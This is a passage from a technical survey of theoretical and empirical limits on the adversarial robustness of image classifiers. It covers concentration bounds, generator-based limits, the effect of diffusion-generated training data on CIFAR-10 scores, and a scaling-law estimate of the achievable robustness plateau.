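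At an l2 budget of 0.49, at least 62% of static pictures lie within reach of any error region that contains 5% of them, but on CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grows only from 5.1% to 5.8%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, so whole photographs vary widely in properties such as average brightness. An attacker who spreads the same budget over a picture's 3,072 values can change its average brightness by only 0.009. If average brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the classifier errs on the brightest 5% of pictures, about 5.8% lie within reach.

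### Replacing the photographs with a generator

The pictures from an image generator have a known distribution, because the generator makes each picture from a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. As the previous section described, Fawzi and colleagues used this known distribution to transfer the Gaussian limit from the lists to the pictures. In the simplest case, the generator has Lipschitz constant $L$, so moving a list by $\eta/L$ changes its picture by at most $\eta$.

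If no class contains more than half of the pictures, an attacker with a budget of $\eta$ can therefore change the label of at least this share of them:

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

For $\eta = 2L$ the share is 83%. Whether $2L$ is a small change depends on the generator. If the pictures have the same average length as the lists, about $\sqrt{d}$, then a change of $2L$ is a fraction $2L/\sqrt{d}$ of a typical picture's length. With $L = 1$, that is 20% for lists of 100 numbers and 2% for lists of 10,000. The share also depends on the number of classes. With equally common classes and a budget of $L$, a sharper version of the formula gives at least 68% for two classes, 89% for ten and 98% for a thousand.

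Fawzi and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early generator that here turned lists of 100 numbers into pictures, on SVHN and on CIFAR-10, and estimated how smooth it was. On CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that an l2 change of at most 10% of a picture's length is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the pictures. Trained classifiers were far below this limit. A change of 0.2% was enough to alter a quarter of the labels for an adversarially trained network, and about 0.02% was enough for two ordinary networks. On SVHN, the limit was 36% and the best network reached 1.4%.

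These limits concern much larger changes than the usual tests do. A CIFAR-10 picture with every value at 0.5 has an l2 length of 27.7, so 10% of its length is 2.8, over five times the usual l2 budget. The theorem also counts every change of label, even when the altered picture belongs to the new class.

Much of the gap between the limit and the classifier's robustness comes from altered pictures that the generator would never produce. When the attacker could use only generated pictures, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood changes of 0.8% instead of 0.2%. Fawzi and colleagues proved that any classifier can close most of such a gap by replacing each incoming picture with the nearest generated picture before labelling it. If an attacker has moved a generated picture by a distance $s$, the nearest generated picture is at most $s$ from the altered one, and so at most $2s$ from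 the original. The modified classifier therefore withstands arbitrary changes at least half as large as those the unmodified classifier withstood when the attacker could use only generated pictures. In practice, finding the nearest generated picture is a hard search problem.

### Does the limit describe the pictures or the generator?

A single smooth generator has to connect all the classes. Between a list that produces a ship and one that produces a frog, there must be lists that produce something in between, or a place where a small step in the list changes the picture abruptly. Real classes may have nothing between them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, therefore used generators that treat each class separately. If a classifier mislabels at least a share $a$ of every class, and all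 but a share $\delta$ of lists satisfy the smoothness condition, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 1 + \delta - \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(a) + \frac{\epsilon}{L}\right)$$

They trained classifiers on generated pictures and tested them on other pictures from the same generators, so that the limit and the scores refer to the same distribution. One dataset consisted of generated digits. The other, which they call ImageNet10, came from BigGAN, a generator for ImageNet. They chose ten classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10 and shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, so the dataset resembles CIFAR-10 more than ImageNet. The table compares the limits with the best scores under projected gradient descent:

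| l2 budget | Digits, best classifier | Digits, limit | ImageNet10, best classifier | ImageNet10, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The ImageNet10 limits assume an error rate of 15%. With a Lipschitz constant of 15 and a budget of 2, $\epsilon/L$ is only 0.13, so the share of pictures within reach of an error grows from 15% to about 18%. The classifiers' accuracy fell by far more than these three percentage points.

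The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the weakest part of the calculation. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by drawing 2,000 random lists near each of 1,000 starting lists and measuring how fast the picture changed. Random sampling tends to miss the steepest direction, so the estimate is too low, and a low $L$ makes the limits too strict. A better estimate would raise the limits and widen the gap between them and the trained classifiers.

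Their MNIST experiments also suggest that the limit depends more on the generator than on the pictures. A generator for all ten digits together had an estimated constant of 27, for which the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives no limit at l2 budgets below 3. The class-by-class generator imitates the same handwritten digits, but it had constants of about 8 to 10 for the digits 0 to 4, and its limit at a budget of 3 was 97.2%. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that if people really do withstand small changes, no smooth generator with very long lists can describe natural images correctly.

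They also proved that if the generator is only approximately right, their limit on the average distance to a change of label rises by $\delta$, the average distance one would have to move the generated pictures to match the distribution of the real ones. At an l2 budget of 0.5, this result is useful only if $\delta$ is well below 0.5, which would require a very accurate generator.

### Restricting errors to ambiguous pictures

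Estimates based on concentration don't use the labels. If all the labels in CIFAR-10 were shuffled, nobody could learn to classify new pictures, but the estimated limit would still be 93.7%. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error regions that resemble those of real classifiers, which tend to fail on pictures that people also find ambiguous.

They took human judgements from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. If $\eta_y$ is the share of people who chose class $y$, and $c$ is the official label, the label uncertainty of a picture is

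$$1 - \eta_c + \max_{y \ne c} \eta_y$$

If everyone agrees with the official label, the uncertainty is 0. If 70% choose the official label "cat" and 25% choose "dog", it is 0.55. It reaches 2 if everyone chooses the same wrong class. Over 80% of the test pictures have an uncertainty below 0.1, and the average is also below 0.1. Among the pictures that leading RobustBench models misclassified, the average was between 0.17 and 0.23.

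Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for a good error region, but required it to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and a clean error rate of about 8%, the results were as follows:

| Condition | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels 8% of unaltered pictures | at most 92% |
| Its errors may lie anywhere | about 90% |
| Its errors lie in a region with uncertain labels | about 82% |
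| Best trained model at the time | 66% |

The new condition lowered the estimate by about 8 points, but it was still 16 points above the best model. The most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 survey scored 75.28% with a clean error rate of 6.4%. The estimate for that error rate would be somewhat higher than 82%, so a gap of at least seven points remains.

The 82% is not an upper limit either. The search had only 5,000 training pictures and may have missed a better region with equally uncertain labels. It also used boxes of equal side length, and boxes had already given much lower estimates than half-spaces. But the change of shape doesn't explain the whole drop, because Zhang and Evans got a higher estimate in every setting when they ran the same search without the uncertainty condition. The threshold of 0.17 comes from existing models, and a better model might make different kinds of errors.

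Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain labels explain more of the vulnerability of current models than concentration does, but another of their experiments indicates that the direct effect of uncertain labels is small. When an adversarially trained network skipped the most ambiguous 2% of test pictures, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The network had failed on about 4,050 of the full 10,000 pictures under attack. Only about 170 of these failures were among the 200 skipped pictures, and the other 96% were on pictures that people mostly agreed about.

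The method needs many human judgements per picture, which few datasets have. Zhang and Evans tried to identify ambiguous pictures from a classifier's probabilities instead, but the pictures they flagged did not match the ones people were unsure about.

### Pairs of pictures that an attacker can make identical

The estimates so far apply to classifiers with a certain error rate. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead looked for a limit that applies even to a classifier with no errors on unaltered pictures. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. An attacker can then turn both into the same picture halfway between them. A classifier has to give that picture one label, so it mislabels the altered version of at least one of the two originals.

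To turn this into a limit, take $k$ pictures from each class and form as many such pairs as possible without using any picture twice. If there are $m$ pairs, every classifier fails on at least $m$ of the $2k$ pictures:

$$\text{lowest possible error rate under attack} = \frac{m}{2k}$$

With 2,000 pictures per class and 300 pairs, the error rate is at least 7.5%. A classical theorem on matching shows that some classifier makes no more errors than that, so the formula is an equality. Optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, extends the result from lists of pictures to whole distributions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same theory to bound the Bayes-optimal error under attack, the lowest error rate possible for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

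The method gives exact answers for simulated data. Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the case of two Gaussian classes whose centres lie on opposite sides of zero. An attacker with an l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ can shift each feature's mean towards zero by $\epsilon$ and erase any feature whose mean is smaller than $\epsilon$. The best classifier uses only what is left. In the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues, this means that no classifier using only the 10,000 weak features can beat the simple average, and that a budget of 0.03 reduces every such classifier to guessing.

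They then applied the method to 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, where the classes were cats and horses. In the l2 norm, adversarially trained networks had higher error rates than the limit, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped working altogether above l2 budgets of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet an attacker would need a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce every classifier to guessing. In the l-infinity norm, the limit on the error rate was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, when an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey.

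A limit of zero on a sample can be badly wrong for the distribution. Suppose two classes both consist of the same random static, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so every classifier has an error rate of 50%. Two such pictures of 3,072 values are typically about 19.6 apart in the l2 norm. With 2,000 pictures per class, the method would find almost no pairs close enough to conflict for budgets up to about 9, and would give a limit near zero, as if a nearly perfect robust classifier existed.

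### How far apart are the classes?

Yang and colleagues checked whether inputs from different classes in real datasets lie more than twice the budget apart, which is their condition for a robust classifier. For every training picture, they found the nearest picture with a different label under the l-infinity norm.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Half of that distance | Customary budget |
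|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 23/255 | 4/255 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes, leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. Distances between test pictures and training pictures of other classes were slightly larger on all four datasets. Therefore, a classifier must exist that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these particular pictures at the usual budgets.

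This finding is weaker than it may seem, because a distance of 0.212 means only that two pictures differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in at least one of their 3,072 values. Almost any two different photographs differ that much, so most pictures would probably remain well separated even if someone assigned the labels at random. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, and that a much larger collection might include pictures from different classes that are closer together. They argue that such cases must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

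The separation result and the theoretical limits are compatible because they concern different classifiers. Yang and colleagues' classifier makes no errors on the sampled pictures, while the concentration limits apply to classifiers that mislabel some share of all pictures, including new ones. A classifier could label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and still mislabel 5% of new ones. Its robust accuracy on new pictures would then be at most 95%, and concentration would lower this maximum by little more than one percentage point, according to the half-space estimate.

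Neither result shows whether anyone can find a good classifier from a limited number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of simulated problems in which ordinary learning is trivial and a perfectly robust classifier always exists. One such problem has inputs of 31 numbers. The first 30 are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. The last number has a tiny magnitude, such as 0.01, and its sign always matches the label.

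A learner can classify every unaltered input correctly using only the sign of the last number. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can hide that sign, and the learner then needs the rule for the other 30 numbers. Any two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of these 30 numbers, so the classes are far apart and a robust classifier exists. But the 30 numbers have over a billion possible combinations, and a million training examples cover less than 0.1% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is about 50%.

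Real networks show a similar pattern, though photographs are surely less arbitrary than this rule. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did much better on training pictures than on test pictures, with and without an attack. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap and improved the test scores of two of the methods they tried.

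## How much does generated training data help, and are the gains real?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified almost every attacked training image correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly. They suspected that CIFAR-10 is too small for training a robust network, and they constructed a simulated problem in which robustness provably requires more data than accuracy on unattacked images.

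### Why robustness needs more examples

In the Gaussian model, each input has $d$ features and a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Feature $i$ comes from a bell curve with mean $y\theta_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner doesn't know the values $\theta_i$, which are typically about 1 in size. The noise $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so without an attacker the task is about equally hard for any $d$.

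Suppose there are 10,000 features, every $\theta_i$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. The learner gets one example, flips its signs if the label is −1, and uses the result as its weights $w$. For a new input $x$, it returns the sign of the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Each weight is mostly noise and has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the errors largely cancel over 10,000 features. Multiplied by the correct label, the weighted sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time.

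An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 lowers this sum by 0.25 times the total absolute size of the weights. The noise makes the weights large, about 4.1 on average, so the attack lowers the sum by about 10,200 and accuracy falls to about 47%. If the weights equaled $\theta$ exactly, each would have size 1, the attack would lower the sum by only 2,500, and the classifier would almost never fail. So a robust classifier exists, but one example isn't enough to find it.

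Averaging more examples removes noise from the weights. For $\sigma = d^{1/4}/2$, the averaging rule needs these numbers of examples:

| Features | Noise $\sigma$ | Examples for 99% clean accuracy | Examples for 99% robust accuracy at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 117 |

A hundredfold increase in dimension multiplies the last column by five at first and then by eight. The factor approaches ten, the square root of 100. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number $n$ of examples needed for a robust classifier satisfies

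$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants and the budget $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4 but not too close to zero. Averaging achieves the upper limit. The lower limit holds for every learning method if the values $\theta_i$ are themselves random. With fewer examples, robust accuracy is hardly better than the 50% that comes from always giving the same answer.

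The lower limit comes from the size of the learner's estimates. After $n$ examples, its best estimate of each $\theta_i$ is typically about $\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ in size. If all these estimates are smaller than $\epsilon$, an attacker can shift each feature by exactly its estimate, which removes all the information the learner could use to tell the two classes apart. The limit includes a logarithm because every estimate must be below $\epsilon$, and the largest of $d$ random estimates is somewhat bigger than a typical one.

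The result depends on the data distribution. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding. With rounding, one training example is enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy, although a linear classifier still needs many. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. Schmidt and colleagues got nearly the best MNIST robustness of the time, at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, just by adding a rounding step to the network.

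### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train for as long as anyone likes without getting worse on test pictures. Adversarially trained networks can't, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling while accuracy on attacked test pictures drops. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, using projected gradient descent with l-infinity budgets:

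| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network that performed best during training. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues did as well on CIFAR-10 as TRADES, a popular later variant whose loss also compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. The robust accuracy of 56.6% reported for TRADES also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES network to the end, its robust accuracy was 49.4%. They used the test set to choose the stopping point, so the early-stopping scores are slightly too high.

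Changing the size of the network did not prevent robust overfitting, and standard remedies such as penalising large weights worked no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was the only remedy that sometimes did better, although its results varied a lot from one pass through the data to the next.

### A million extra pictures

The extra pictures for CIFAR-10 usually came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive images. They made a large difference. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, cite one type of network that reached 65.87% robust accuracy with them and 57.14% without, at the usual budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues tried to close this gap with generated pictures instead:

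1. Train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures.
2. Generate a large number of new pictures and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Train a robust classifier on a mixture of real and generated pictures, attacking both kinds.

The best generator tested was DDPM, an early diffusion model. A large network trained on the generated pictures reached 59.83% robust accuracy even when the classifier that labelled them was only 74.47% accurate, so the labels didn't have to be perfect.

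In the same year, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, independently got similar gains from images generated by DDPM. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues also used a second attack. The networks are WideResNets, whose names give the number of layers and a measure of width.

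| Work | Generated pictures | Network | Without generated pictures | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 28-10 | 54.4% | 60.7% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 70-16 | 57.1% | 66.1% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, 2021 | 10 million | 34-10 | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 28-10 | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 70-16 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

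With one million generated images, the 28-10 network gained 2.6 points more from EDM than it had from DDPM. Better images may not explain the whole difference, because Wang and colleagues also told the generator which class to draw, which removed the need for separate labels, and kept only the one million images, out of five million, that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For the 70-16 network, going from one million to 50 million images added another five points, but training also ran for five times as many epochs. They report that EDM images eliminated robust overfitting.

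Generated pictures also raise certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on any attack, so a weak attack can't explain gains like these. Using randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues certified 66.2% of test pictures at an l2 budget of about 110/255 when they trained with generated pictures. With the same method, they certified 58.6% without extra pictures and 63.8% with 500,000 additional real ones.

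By 2025, a classifier trained only on generated pictures could be about as robust as one trained partly on real ones. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues used the EDM pictures to train a vision transformer, a network that splits each picture into patches and learns how they relate. Their best version scored 74.97% under AutoAttack, 0.3 points below the leader in Bunzel's survey. A smaller version, tested with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, scored 56.9% when trained on real pictures alone, 73.8% when 90% of the training pictures were generated, and 73.6% when all of them were. On ImageNet, earlier attempts with generated pictures brought only limited gains, according to Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*.

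### How good are the generated pictures?

The usual measure of generated pictures is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. A tester runs real and generated pictures through Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and records a list of its internal values, or features, for each picture. FID compares the averages and the spread of these features:

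$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of real and generated pictures. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ record how much the features vary and how they vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 5 and 6 and the standard deviations are 2 and 4, FID is 1 + 4 = 5. A lower FID is better. On CIFAR-10, DDPM scores 3.17 and EDM 1.97, although Wang and colleagues could see no difference between the two models' pictures.

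A low FID does not guarantee useful training data. A generator that copied its training pictures would have an FID near zero but add nothing new. Sehwag and colleagues found that StyleGAN, an older type of generator, had a slightly better FID than DDPM. But adding StyleGAN pictures lowered the robust accuracy of their 34-10 network from 53.1% to 52.5%, while adding DDPM pictures raised it to 60.6%.

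### Does robustness carry over to real pictures?

Sehwag and colleagues proved a limit on how much robustness a classifier can lose between generated and real pictures. Let $\text{Rob}(h,D)$ be the average distance from a picture in distribution $D$ to the nearest input that classifier $h$ gets wrong. If the real distribution $D$ and the generated distribution $\tilde D$ have the same share of each class, then

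$$|\text{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \text{Rob}(h,D)| \;\le\; \text{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions. Each generated picture is paired with a real picture of the same class, cats with cats and dogs with dogs, and the distance is the smallest average difference between paired pictures that any such pairing can achieve.

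The proof needs only one such pairing. Suppose a generated cat lies 0.8 from the nearest error and 0.2 from its real partner. An attacker can reach the same error from the real cat by moving at most 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. On average, then, real pictures can be farther from errors than generated ones by at most the average distance within pairs. The same argument works in the other direction. The bound can't be improved in general, because for any classifier there is a generated distribution that reaches it exactly.

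This gives a lower limit on how robust a classifier trained only on generated pictures will be on real ones:

$$\text{Rob(real)} \;\ge\; \text{Rob(training pictures)} - \text{overfitting gap} - \text{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The overfitting gap is the difference in robustness between the generated pictures used in training and new ones from the same generator. More pictures can reduce this gap, but only a better generator can reduce the last term of the bound. The bound concerns the average distance to an error, from which we can infer little about robust accuracy at a fixed budget. If half of all pictures are already misclassified (distance 0) and the other half lie 1.8 from an error, the average is 0.9, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is only 50%.

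Samples are a poor guide to this distance in high dimensions, as the earlier example of random static showed. Sehwag and colleagues therefore trained networks to tell real from generated pictures while an attacker altered both. Their measure, ARC, adds up how far the network's accuracy stays above 50% as the attacker's budget grows:

$$\text{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \left(\text{accuracy at budget } \epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d\epsilon$$

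The Wasserstein distance between Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres, which have radii of 1 and 1.3, is 0.3. A perfect network can tell the spheres apart until the budget reaches 0.15, so ARC is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, a quarter of the distance. For other distributions, the distance is at least four times the ideal ARC, so a small ARC doesn't prove that two distributions are close.

The attacker is essential to this measure. Without one, a network could tell DDPM pictures from real ones 98.3% of the time, and the other generators did hardly worse. With even a very small budget for the attacker, it could no longer recognise DDPM pictures. To compare the generators, Sehwag and colleagues trained the same small network on one million pictures from each and tested it on real CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255:

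| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, which a random ordering would do about once in 5,040 tries, but FID ranked DiffBigGAN ahead of three generators whose images were more useful. Training on DDPM images alone also worked better than training on the 50,000 real images, which gave 48.7%.

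### Are the pictures too close to the test set?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that generated pictures may inflate robustness scores. A very large set of generated pictures will include some that closely resemble particular test pictures, so a network may in effect train on near-copies of its test. Pan and colleagues measured the similarity between pictures by their features rather than pixel by pixel, and report three findings:

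- Generated datasets are much more similar to the test set than the original training pictures are.
- The test pictures that benefit most from generated data are the ones with the highest similarity scores.
- Training on a small fraction of the generated pictures, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

They call this an "implicit information advantage" and conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate robustness on new pictures.

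The number of generated pictures alone would produce the first finding, even if they came from a perfect generator with no connection to the test set. If pictures vary in $k$ independent ways, the distance from a new picture to the nearest of $N$ random ones shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$. With $k = 20$, a thousand times as many pictures bring the nearest one 29% closer. Gowal and colleagues had also found no special link to the test set when they compared DDPM pictures with equally large samples of training, test and other generated pictures. The nearest neighbour was a training picture in 29.3% of cases and a test picture in 29.2%.

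The 1% result is more striking, but it requires using the test set to choose the pictures, which nobody does when generating training data normally. It shows that pictures near the test set are enough for a high score, but it doesn't show that ordinary training depends on them. If the full set had 50 million pictures, 1% would still be 500,000, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

The chosen pictures may also be the most realistic ones. Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM pictures into ten groups by how easily a network could tell them from real pictures, not by their similarity to test pictures. Training on the most realistic group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than training on the least realistic.

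Generated pictures that are close to the test pictures make a score misleading only if they are closer to the test pictures than to other new pictures of the same kind. Otherwise the generated data cover the whole distribution well, and the score is a fair estimate for that distribution. Test pictures could have an unfair advantage if some of them nearly duplicate training pictures, because the generator learned from the training pictures. Researchers could also give test pictures an unfair advantage by using test scores to choose generators and training settings.

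### Where the gains could come from

Generated pictures might help because they carry more information about the distribution, because their variety makes training smoother and stops the network from memorising a fixed set, or because they happen to lie close to the test pictures. Three experiments would help to separate these explanations:

| Experiment | If information matters | If smoother training matters | If closeness to the test set matters |
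|---|---|---|---|
| Test on newly collected pictures of the same kind | The gain remains | The gain remains | The gain shrinks |
| Remove the generated pictures nearest the test set, or the same number nearest other unseen real pictures | Both removals cost about the same | Neither removal costs much | Removing those nearest the test set costs much more |
| Replace generated pictures with equally varied but unrealistic ones | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |

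Gowal and colleagues ran a version of the last experiment by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the real pictures of each class and drawing a million very blurry pictures from it. These raised the robust accuracy of the 28-10 network by 0.93 points at the best mixture, compared with 6.29 points for DDPM pictures. Variety alone therefore gives perhaps a seventh of the gain, though realistic pictures might also smooth training better than blurry ones.

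A generator trained on 50,000 pictures can't contain more information about the world than those pictures and its own design provide, but its design may extract things from the pictures that a classifier's training misses. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this. Training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal features consistently improved adversarial training, so diffusion models can help in ways other than supplying pictures that might resemble the test set.

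Generated data helps much more when the generator was trained on more real pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% using a million pictures from a generator trained only on that dataset, and to 31.30% using a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The information explanation predicts this larger gain, but Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have been trained on some of the test pictures.

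Simulated data avoid this problem, because a generator can supply a new test set at any time. Sehwag and colleagues treated StyleGAN's output as the whole data distribution, trained a small network on 2,000 to 10 million of its images, and tested it on 100,000 others. Robust accuracy kept rising with the number of training images, both on the new StyleGAN images and on the real CIFAR-10 test set. The scores are too high, because they used a weak four-step attack to save computation. But the trend on the StyleGAN images can't come from a flawed test set, because every test image was a new sample from the distribution the network was learning.

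## What is the highest score possible, and how do people compare?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen as networks, training sets and computing budgets have grown. To estimate how much further it could rise, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's test loss from its size and training data. They compared the predicted maximum accuracy with people's accuracy at labelling attacked pictures.

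### A scaling law for robustness

The study used 238 training runs and more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. For the fit, the team trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images' FID ranged from 1.65, the most realistic, to 35.54. Almost every image appeared only once per run. The test attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with 40 steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

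For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ pictures, the main formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third stays the same however large both become. Less realistic pictures raise the third term and lower the second, so adding more of them helps less. The loss $L$ reflects performance on both clean and attacked pictures, and a straight line fitted to the trained networks converts it to accuracy under attack:

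$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the effect of FID from only some of their picture sets, and their formula then accurately predicted the losses on two others. The formula also showed that the previous record network, by Wang and colleagues, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the old record.

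Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million generated samples, with some real pictures mixed in. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The table applies the formula to this network and to two cases without any limit on size or data:

| Case | Network term | Data term | Fixed term | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best network, with an FID of 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% |
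| Unlimited size and data, with an FID of 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited size and data, with perfect pictures | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The first prediction is close to the measured score, although accuracy under PGD is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The last row gives the predicted plateau, near 90%.

Progress towards the plateau would be extremely slow. Even if a trainer divides computation between network and data in the best way, using ten times as much removes only about a quarter of the loss that can still be removed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect pictures. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. According to the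 formula, that computation would be best used on a network with about 3 trillion parameters, trained on about 45 trillion pictures.

### How firm is the plateau?

The plateau is an extrapolation rather than a proved limit. The largest run used in the fit has a predicted loss of 0.73, far above the 0.48 at which the curve levels off. A second formula in the same paper fits the runs about as well but levels off at 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87%. Prescott and colleagues had already used a half-space search to show that concentration of measure alone allows nearly 94%.

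The formula also describes only one type of network and one way of training it. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the score of the 73.71% network to 75.28% without training it further. That was still the highest CIFAR-10 score in Bunzel's 2026 survey. The formula has no term for changes made after training, so better methods could raise the plateau as well as speed up progress towards it.

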